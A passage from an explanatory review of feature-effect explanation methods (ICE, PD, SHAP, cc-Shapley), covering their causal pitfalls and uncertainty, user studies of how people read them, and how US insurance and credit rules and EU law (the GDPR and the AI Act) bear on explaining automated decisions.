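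Loftus and colleagues prove that, for any prediction model, an ICE curve shows what they call the natural direct effect of a feature on the model's output, and a PD curve shows the average of these effects. To find a natural direct effect, an analyst sets the feature to a new value, lets the features it influences respond, and then resets those features to their observed values. The result is the original case with one feature changed, which is also the input for an ICE curve.

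This theorem needs no causal assumptions, but it applies only to the model's output. The back-door result applies to the real outcome and needs strong assumptions. If changing a feature doesn't affect any other feature, its direct and total effects on the model's output are the same.

Loftus and colleagues propose causal dependence plots to show total effects. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features, uses it to work out how the other features would change when the plotted feature is set to each grid value, and runs the prediction model on the results. For a random forest trained on the salary data, this curve rose strongly with parental income. The PD curve rose only slightly, so it was a poor guide to both the true total effect and the true direct effect, which is negative.

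SHAP values leave out the same indirect effects, because the PD functions used to compute them don't let a change in one feature affect another. If P = 1 and F = 2, the salary formula gives a SHAP value of −0.25 for parental income and about 0.31 for funding. The effect that parental income has on salary through school funding is counted entirely under funding. For the random forest, Loftus and colleagues found that SHAP and ALE plots looked much like the PD plot.

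In a real data set on proteins in human cells, a neural network predicted the level of one protein, p44/42, from the levels of others. The PD, ALE and SHAP plots showed the prediction generally falling as the level of the protein PKA increased. But the prediction rose when the proteins that PKA influences were allowed to respond, according to a published causal graph.

Total effects matter when an auditor checks for discrimination, because a model can disadvantage a group through features that depend on group membership. A causal dependence plot can show the effect of a variable that the predictive model does not use, as long as the causal model includes that variable. But a wrong causal model produces a misleading plot. Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of curves from the candidate causal models if the analyst is unsure whether parental income affects funding.

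### When a symptom distorts the explanation

SHAP values can also suggest effects that do not exist. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose depends on both the meal and the disease:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

In their example, 15% of patients are diabetic and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule gives the chance of diabetes for any combination of glucose and carbohydrates. At a glucose reading of 130, the chance is 87% for a patient who ate 40 units of carbohydrates and 21% for one who ate 60. The larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading, which makes diabetes a less likely explanation.

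A good model therefore predicts less risk for patients who ate more, and the Shapley value for a large breakfast tends to be negative. Breakfast size and diabetes are unrelated in the whole population and become related only among patients with the same glucose reading. Statisticians call glucose a collider here, because it is an effect of both. The negative Shapley value does not show that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

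Martin and Haufe analyse observational Shapley values, but interventional Shapley values and PD plots give the same impression in this example. Every ICE curve for carbohydrates falls, so the PD curve, which is their average, falls too. That curve can't be read causally, because glucose is an effect of eating carbohydrates, which violates the back-door conditions.

#### Setting the context instead of observing it

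Martin and Haufe's solution changes how the calculation treats the features that are already known. An observational Shapley value averages differences of the form

E[Y | xⱼ, S] − E[Y | S]

where xⱼ is the feature being scored and S is a set of known features. Causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values, replace these with

E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

so the features in S are set by an intervention. If a doctor set a patient's glucose to 130 with an infusion, the reading would reveal nothing about the patient's breakfast or diabetes. Carbohydrates therefore get a value of zero. Knowing about the meal still makes a glucose reading more informative, but glucose gets the credit for that.

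A second simulated example uses body mass index (BMI), current blood glucose and average blood sugar as features. A high BMI gets a negative Shapley value, even though on its own it is associated with a higher risk of diabetes. Two thirds of the weight in that value is on comparisons where at least one blood measurement is already known, and both measurements are colliders. The cc-Shapley value for a high BMI is positive.

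Martin and Haufe also used the protein data, this time to predict PKA. Taken alone, the protein PKC had a slight positive association with PKA. The Shapley values for PKC were mixed or even negative, while the cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association. This fits their argument, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct attributions for these data.

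A cc-Shapley value is still not a causal effect. In the breakfast example, glucose gets a high score although it is a symptom, and lowering it for the test would not cure anyone. The value also does not describe a particular fitted model. A model that uses both features responds to carbohydrates, so a score of zero for carbohydrates would mislead an analyst who is checking that model. The method also requires a known causal graph without hidden common causes, and the analyst has to train two new models for every combination of a feature and a set of known features.

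### How uncertain the curves are

In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) describe a researcher who fits a random forest to 918 heart disease records. A conditional version of the PD plot shows predicted risk rising with age, with a small bump around 55. The researcher can't tell whether the bump is real or would disappear with another sample.

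Molnar and colleagues treat a PD curve as an estimate of the ground-truth curve. The estimate can be wrong because the learning algorithm may be biased, the fitted model depends on its training sample, and the curve averages over a limited number of cases. A confidence interval based on one fixed model accounts for only the last of these errors. They therefore refit the model several times on different samples, average the curves, and calculate a confidence interval from the differences between them.

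Suppose five refits of the lender's model estimate the effect of a large debt as 10, 14, 15, 16 and 20 percentage points. The mean is 15 and its standard error is 1.6, so the usual 95% interval is about 10.5 to 19.5. This interval is correct if the five training samples are independent. In practice the samples usually overlap, which makes the estimates too similar, so Molnar and colleagues increase the variance to compensate. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) applies the same approach to data with missing values, where the filled-in values add further uncertainty.

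*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to measure the sources of error in feature effect estimates. For one feature with interactions, differences between refitted models accounted for 96% of the variance in the PD curve of a well-tuned boosted tree model, so an interval based on a single fit would have missed nearly all of that variance.

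They also examined whether to average over the training data or data held out from training. Using the training data added almost no bias, even for models that overfitted, although held-out data are safer in theory. Holding out a fifth of the data made the curves noisier because the average covered fewer cases. Cross-validation usually gave the most stable PD curves. It trains five models, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and averages the curves computed on the left-out parts. The choice of data mattered more for ALE plots, which need enough cases in every interval.

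Refitting can't reveal an error that every refitted model shares. In a simulation by Heiß and colleagues with two features correlated at 0.9, the PD curve of the tuned tree model had a mean squared error of 0.301 with 1,250 cases, of which 0.012 was variance and the rest was bias. With 10,000 cases, the error was still 0.180, of which 0.004 was variance. A confidence interval based on refits would have been narrow and centered on the wrong values. A spline model with pairwise interactions, which suited the true formula, had an error of only 0.009 with 1,250 cases.

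Comparing different kinds of model can expose some of this bias. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the PD curves of all models whose accuracy is close to the best, and resamples these models to calculate an interval. This would be useful for the car data, where three models disagreed about the direction of an effect. However, an unrecorded common cause can shift all the models' curves in the same direction, and the interval would not show that shift.

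## Experiments with people who read the explanations

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues ran the most direct test of how people read ICE-style curves and attributions. They recruited 818 people online, about three quarters of whom were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it.

In the main comparison, 438 of these people judged the same loan model, each using one of six displays. One display showed a single applicant's ICE curves, which Kaufman and colleagues call ceteris-paribus profiles. Two showed SHAP values, one as a waterfall plot, which adds the contributions one by one to the average prediction, and the other as a force plot, which puts them all in one horizontal bar. The other three were LIME's bar chart, a table of contributions from the software package ELI5, and if-then rules from a method called Anchors.

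For each applicant, participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards approval or rejection. The comprehension score counts their correct answers, while the other two scores add up their opinions.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
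| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| ICE-style curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The curves did far worse than the four attribution displays, but the questions favoured attribution. About two thirds of the LIME group's points came from naming the features that pushed the decision each way, which a LIME or SHAP chart shows directly. Readers of the curves had to work this out, and the answer can depend on which value of the feature is used for comparison. In the earlier example of model P, being in band 3 raises the applicant's predicted risk compared with band 1 but lowers it compared with band 4.

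Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ICE-style curves were not designed to show importance, but they could not ask questions better suited to the curves because the other displays lacked the information to answer them. They also used SHAP's order of importance for all the displays, so LIME's small lead over SHAP reflects the design of the charts rather than the methods.

Part of the gap came from labelling. In a follow-up experiment, some readers could hover over the curves to see labels giving the model's output and the direction and size of each feature's effect. Their comprehension was 0.68 standard deviations higher than that of readers without the labels. The labelled display was a hybrid of the two methods, since the labels showed each feature's effect as an attribution does.

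### Noticing an unfair model

The loan model was biased, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data. Readers of the ICE-style curves perceived the least bias and trusted the model most, although their display showed how the prediction would change if only the applicant's sex changed. Across all six displays, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), and Kaufman and colleagues traced this mostly to those people noticing more bias. High trust in this study therefore suggests that a reader missed some of the bias.

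Another follow-up showed each participant one of two versions of a bar display. One version added ICE-style curves when the reader hovered over a feature, and the other removed the axes to simplify the chart. Participants who saw the version with curves perceived less bias, by 0.27 standard deviations, and reported more trust, by 0.20, while comprehension hardly differed. The curves may have distracted readers from the bias, but the versions also differed in their axes, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered.

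*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) compared four styles of explanation in an experiment with more than 160 crowd workers. The results suggested that some styles are better at exposing unfairness across a whole model and others at exposing unequal treatment of particular cases. The experiment measured people's judgements of fairness, which also depended on their prior views, so it doesn't show which style they understood best.

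### Asking SHAP readers what would happen

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked what-if questions, but only of people reading SHAP values. In two experiments, 546 online participants studied the predicted prices of two houses in Boston. Each person saw two of three displays (a bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot) and answered nine questions about each.

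According to the regression for the first experiment, a typical reader of a bar chart correctly answered about 87% of the basic questions, such as whether a feature was among the top three contributors. The figure was only about 44% for questions about positive and negative effects, and 49% for questions that required adding contributions. Readers did not do clearly better with waterfall plots, which are meant to show the addition, than with bar charts, and they did worse with force plots. Redesigned plots in the second experiment made little difference.

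Two of the questions on positive and negative effects asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP values cannot answer this, yet 91% of participants said that the price would rise or fall. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of inference is unreliable. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, since people would expect more crime to lower the price of a house. They consider this a serious problem because readers then mistake their own beliefs about the world for the model's behaviour. In the combined data, people who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

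*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports similar preliminary results. Participants who saw Shapley explanations wrongly believed that they knew how to obtain a different outcome. Counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would alter the decision, significantly helped people to act, as did transparent explanations of how the algorithm works. But the counterfactuals did not significantly improve understanding, and they made people worse at generalising to other cases. An ICE curve might avoid this drawback because it shows many what-if answers instead of one, but the study did not test ICE curves.

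None of these experiments asked readers of ICE curves and readers of SHAP values the same what-if questions. The case for using ICE curves to answer such questions therefore rests on mathematics, which guarantees that the curve contains the answer but not that an ordinary reader will find it.

### Feeling sure and being right

People often believe they understand how something works, such as a bicycle, until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for it among readers of SHAP values in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Forty people recruited through a university mailing list worked with a moderator, and 107 online workers worked alone. Most of the 147 participants had no practical experience of AI.

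Participants acted as private lenders. They studied a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded according to its SHAP value, and could load more sets of 16. They could also use a simple what-if tool to see the model's prediction for a hypothetical request. They then took an eight-question test, in which they predicted the model's output for a new applicant six times and picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants twice.

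| | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Own understanding before any explanation (out of 7) | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers (out of 8) | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Participants would have answered 1.86 questions correctly on average by guessing. The online group's final rating of their own understanding was lower than their rating before they saw any explanation. If the study had ended after the second rating, SHAP would have appeared to improve understanding.

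Nobody took the test without SHAP values, so the experiment doesn't show that they are useless. The task was also hard, because participants had to infer the behaviour of a whole model from explanations of single cases. Six participants thought aloud while they worked. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some assumed that the effect of a feature such as the number of dependents always ran in one direction, and they called the model illogical when the effect reversed. PD and ICE plots show such reversals directly, but Chromik and colleagues did not include them.

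In Wetzel's (2025) master's thesis, *Pairwise Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Models on Tabular Data*, 129 participants evaluated several methods, including PD plots, ordinary SHAP values and a new display that maps how SHAP values shift during training. Participants felt they understood the new display well, but their objective scores were lower with it than with PD plots or ordinary SHAP values. More educated participants also reported better understanding without scoring any higher. Seeing two explanations improved understanding of the model by roughly the sum of what each contributed alone. This gives some support for showing a curve and an attribution together, but it doesn't indicate that they make each other clearer.

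*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study in which ten novices and ten experts used a program that offers PD plots, SHAP values and a ranking of features. Eighteen of the 20 participants completed the task of producing and analysing a PD plot, and 16 did so for SHAP. Participants mostly rated the explanations as useful and accurate, and novices were somewhat more positive than experts. But the study had no group without explanations and no separate test of what people had learned about the model, so these ratings reveal little about whether the explanations helped people understand it.

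Professionals make similar mistakes. In a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, data scientists and engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to uncover problems in the data or the model, according to Chromik and colleagues. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adds that the participants were less likely to understand SHAP plots than simpler explanations, and found the plots more mentally demanding.

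### Interactive "what if" tools

A static ICE plot shows only what its author chose to plot. Interactive programs let readers explore their own questions, and such programs existed before SHAP. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes Prospector, which draws a PD display for each feature and circles the current case's value. The analyst can change any value and see how the prediction changes. Prospector can also sort the features by how much a change would affect the prediction and mark the change it suggests.

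*The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a later program that draws a curve for one case using ten evenly spaced values. It calls this curve a partial dependence plot, but the standard term is ICE curve. A horizontal line marks the threshold for a positive decision, so a rejected applicant could see where the curve crosses it. The program also draws ordinary PD plots.

A more recent tool, *PDPilot*, helps analysts make sense of the overlapping curves in a large ICE plot. When the analyst selects a cluster of curves for one feature, the program highlights the same cases in the plots for all the other features. Histograms above each plot compare the selected cases with the full data set, which gives the analyst clues about what distinguishes them.

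Professionals seem to want both kinds of explanation. Fred Hohman and colleagues built Gamut in 2019 to study how data scientists understand models. According to *GAM Coach* (2023), Gamut combined the curves of an additive model with explanations of single cases, and *FINCH* (2025) reports that users often switched between the two. This doesn't show whether switching helped them understand the model more accurately.

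*Outcome-Explorer* (2021) describes an interactive tool based on a causal model. Participants rated their understanding significantly higher with a version of it than with SHAP. The interfaces compared also differed significantly in how often participants changed features that had no effect on the outcome, which is a better clue to understanding than a rating. The tool differs from SHAP in being both interactive and causal, so its advantage can't be credited to what-if exploration alone.

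*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, found that interactive explanations improve understanding in some studies and not in others. It also cites evidence that novices benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason. Chromik's participants answered only about a third of the questions correctly, even though they had a what-if function.

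### Where readers get stuck

Some of the difficulty in reading these plots comes from how the curves look. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) asked people how much mental effort it took to read the curves of additive models, which look much like PD curves. The number of kinks in a curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in their ratings. The jagged curves that tree models produce are therefore probably tiring to read, though people may not misread them more often.

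Attribution charts can also confuse readers. In interviews for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), one LIME user could not understand the ranges into which LIME sorts feature values. LIME's chart also showed that a feature made the predicted class less likely, but not which class became more likely. SHAP's chart did show which class became more likely, but it drew long bars even when every contribution was small.

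Nearly all of these experiments used tabular data with a few named features, mostly about loans or houses. Participants were usually online workers or students with nothing at stake, and few worked with the displays for more than an hour. There is even less evidence about regional curves. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, 25 people answered multiple-choice questions about these curves, but everyone saw them before the rival display, so the order may have affected the comparison.

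*The explanation dialogues* (2025) instead asked experts to judge explanations against the requirements of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Several found the SHAP plot confusing, and two thought it might mislead. One expert said the plot made the model understandable, and another would have preferred written text. Some thought the plot could still show a customer where to inquire further, and one said customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

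## What regulators and courts ask to be explained

Laws that require explanations differ in who receives the explanation and what it must cover. US insurance regulators review whole pricing models, Americans who are refused credit are entitled to the main reasons, and Europeans can ask how an automated decision about them was made. The insurance guidance names PD plots and Shapley values as suitable methods, but the credit and data protection rules prescribe no method, so how well a particular method fits those rules is a matter of interpretation.

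### Insurance prices in the United States

Insurers generally file their pricing rules for car and home insurance with state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) lists the information a regulator may need when prices are based on a random forest or gradient boosting model. It ranks the items from level 1, which a regulator needs to begin a review, to level 4, which matters only if serious concerns remain.

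One level 1 item concerns how each variable relates to the outcome the model predicts, such as claim frequency or cost. The NAIC suggests PD, ALE or Shapley plots, with at least one for every variable. The insurer should also give a rational explanation for each relationship, although proving causation is "neither practical nor expected". A variable without such an explanation may deserve closer scrutiny.

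This is guidance, not law, and the appendix does not require every item in every filing. In a draft manual for its own reviewers, the NAIC (2025) states that it assumes no regulatory authority and that state regulators judge compliance with state law. NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, objected to a draft of the white paper that now includes the appendix. It argued that the draft told regulators to demand evidence of causation or intuitiveness, although no law required such evidence and a white paper could not impose that requirement.

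#### What one curve per variable leaves out

A PD plot suits this request because it describes the whole model, which one policyholder's ICE curve or SHAP values do not. But an insurer could supply a PD curve for every variable and still leave out something important.

Suppose a high-powered car adds $400 to the predicted yearly claims of young drivers, who are 20% of customers, and subtracts $100 for everyone else. The average change is zero, so the PD curve is flat and a regulator looking at it would see no reason to ask about engine power. A SHAP dependence plot would show that the effect varies, but the rise for young drivers would be only $200, because SHAP assigns engine power half of its interaction with age. An ICE plot would show the full $400.

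The appendix does not mention ICE plots, but a regulator could find the interaction through other items in it. Under these items, the insurer should explain any interactions it uses and report the maximum depth of its trees. The NAIC considers eight or more levels of splits extremely high, and a tree that deep can combine eight variables in one interaction.

The appendix also warns that PD calculations assume the variables are independent. But the table of correlations between variables is only a level 3 item, for models that have already raised concerns. A regulator could therefore accept a set of PD curves without knowing which ones rely on extrapolation.

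Another level 3 item covers sensitivity tests, which look for large jumps in premium after a small change in one characteristic. The NAIC suggests graphing the model's average prediction at each level of the characteristic, but does not specify whether the average should be marginal or conditional. In the lending example, that choice changed the effect of a large debt from 15 percentage points to 3.

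A premium calculator would show a driver how a different car would change her own premium, which neither average can show. The NAIC lists such a calculator as a way for regulators to test small changes. Changing one characteristic in the calculator gives a point on an ICE curve for the final price. This curve is more useful than one for the model's output because insurers may sort predictions into price tiers, and a change within a tier doesn't affect the driver's premium. But drivers may never see this material, much of which is probably confidential.

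### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reason or reasons. A lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against them, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

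In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that these duties apply even when a lender uses complex algorithms. The CFPB also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the accuracy of those approximations.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) stated that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if it did not contain the real reason for their decision. For example, a lender whose model rejected someone because of their profession could not just tick a box for insufficient income.

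The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports the bureau's reasoning that even lawful guidance should return only if needed to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation, but creditors must still give specific reasons under the Act and Regulation B.

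#### How lenders turn attributions into reasons

To write a notice, a lender can rank the factors that counted against the applicant and match the top few to standard phrases known as reason codes. The commentary on Regulation B accepts various ranking methods and describes two. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

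These methods were designed for scorecards that add up points for each factor. In such a model, a factor's shortfall from the average of all applicants equals the size of its SHAP value. SHAP is therefore a natural way to extend the method to models with interactions, in which a factor has no fixed number of points. But the choice of comparison group can then change the reasons.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example accepts applicants whose predicted chance of default is 15% or less. It refuses the applicant with a low income and a large debt, whose predicted chance is 40%. The applicants who only just pass are those with a low income and a small debt.

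| Comparison group | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt | First reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 14 | 11.5 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed | 0 | 25 | Debt |

Each row follows one of the commentary's two comparisons, but the first notice lists income before debt and the second omits income. Either a higher income or a small debt would have been enough on its own to get her the loan.

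Observational SHAP values can attribute part of a prediction to a factor that the model does not use, which would conflict with the requirement to report factors actually scored. Random noise can also change the reasons, as it did in Hwang and colleagues' repeated runs.

#### Accurate reasons that mislead

A notice can list the right factors and still mislead the applicant about what to change. Models P and Q gave an applicant the same SHAP value for how long she had been a customer, so a refusal under either could list "length of time as a customer". Most readers would take this to mean that they should wait and apply again, but waiting would help her only under Q.

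Her ICE curve would show the difference, but ICE curves can also miss the reasons for a decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a recent default or an unpaid tax bill, and an applicant has both. As with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's two-input rule, changing either one alone makes no difference, so both ICE curves are flat and suggest that there was no reason for the refusal. SHAP gives the two factors equal values, which is a more sensible statement of reasons, but an applicant who then paid the tax bill would be refused again because of the default.

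Attribution therefore fits the wording of Regulation B better than ICE does, and a PD plot fits worst because it is the same for every applicant. A lender that also wanted to help people reapply could list the changes that, alone or together, would have led to approval, though Regulation B does not require this.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, known in court documents as CK, asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although its assessment had led the operator to refuse her.

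An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, and a court in Vienna then had to decide what the company must disclose. The Vienna court's expert recommended disclosing the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The court referred the matter to the EU's highest court.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that this explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

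The Court of Justice reasoned that the right to contest a decision does not fully serve its purpose unless people can first understand the reasons for the decision. One expert in *The explanation dialogues* took a less strict view.

The judgment also comes close to describing an ICE curve. Under the judgment, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. The national court may adopt this example, but the judgment does not require every company to follow it. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release, says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

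Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

#### How close an ICE curve comes

The Court's remark covers more than a single ICE curve can show, since a variation can involve several items of a person's data at once. For the applicant with a default and an unpaid tax bill, two flat curves would accurately show that removing either one leaves the result unchanged, but they would not show that removing both changes it.

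A PD curve could mislead an applicant. Suppose the lender in the earlier example accepted only predictions of 12% or less. The PD curve falls to 10% for a small debt, so the applicant with a low income might expect to be accepted if she paid off most of her debt. But her own prediction would fall only to 15%, and the lender would refuse her again.

SHAP values would help with a different part of the judgment, because they show which data affected the result and by how much compared with an average. They can't show how a variation in the data would have changed the result. A company could reasonably provide a short list of the most important data with an ICE curve for each, plus any combined change that would have reversed the decision.

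The curves could be useful even for data that a person cannot change. The expert's examples of CK's data included her date of birth and sex. If her curve for sex showed that a man with otherwise identical data would have passed, she would have grounds to contest the refusal. A flat curve for sex would not rule out discrimination, because the model could still treat women differently through other data associated with sex.

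All of this assumes that the explanation comes from the model and data behind the decision. The information CK received did not match the actual assessment, and a different plot would not have fixed that. Even with the right model, a company could make explanations misleading by manipulating the model's predictions for unrealistic cases.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask an organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety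 or fundamental rights.

The leasing industry association Leaseurope points out that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right in CK's case concerns fully automated decisions, so Article 86 is likely to matter most when an employee makes the decision using a score.

#### Whether Article 86 applies yet

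The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) gave the same date for Article 86 in a consumer manual written before the Act was amended. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed many of the rules for the listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, but only those in the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right has formally applied since August 2, 2026.

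It is less clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the Chapter III rules start to apply, unless the systems' design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could let a bank refuse an Article 86 request about a credit model it uses today. A customer could reply that legislators listed the sections they wanted to delay and left Article 86 out. The wording supports both arguments, but the GDPR right does not depend on which one is correct.

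#### The model's role in a human decision

When a model's score largely determines a decision, a ranked list of SHAP values is a plausible way to present the decision's main elements. Neither this list nor a PD or ICE plot explains the system's role in the decision. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant partly because of her score and partly because of irregular payments on her bank statements. A SHAP chart would explain the score but leave out the bank statements. An ICE curve might show that a smaller debt would have produced a passing score, but the officer could still have refused the loan. The applicant would also need to know how much weight the officer gave the score.
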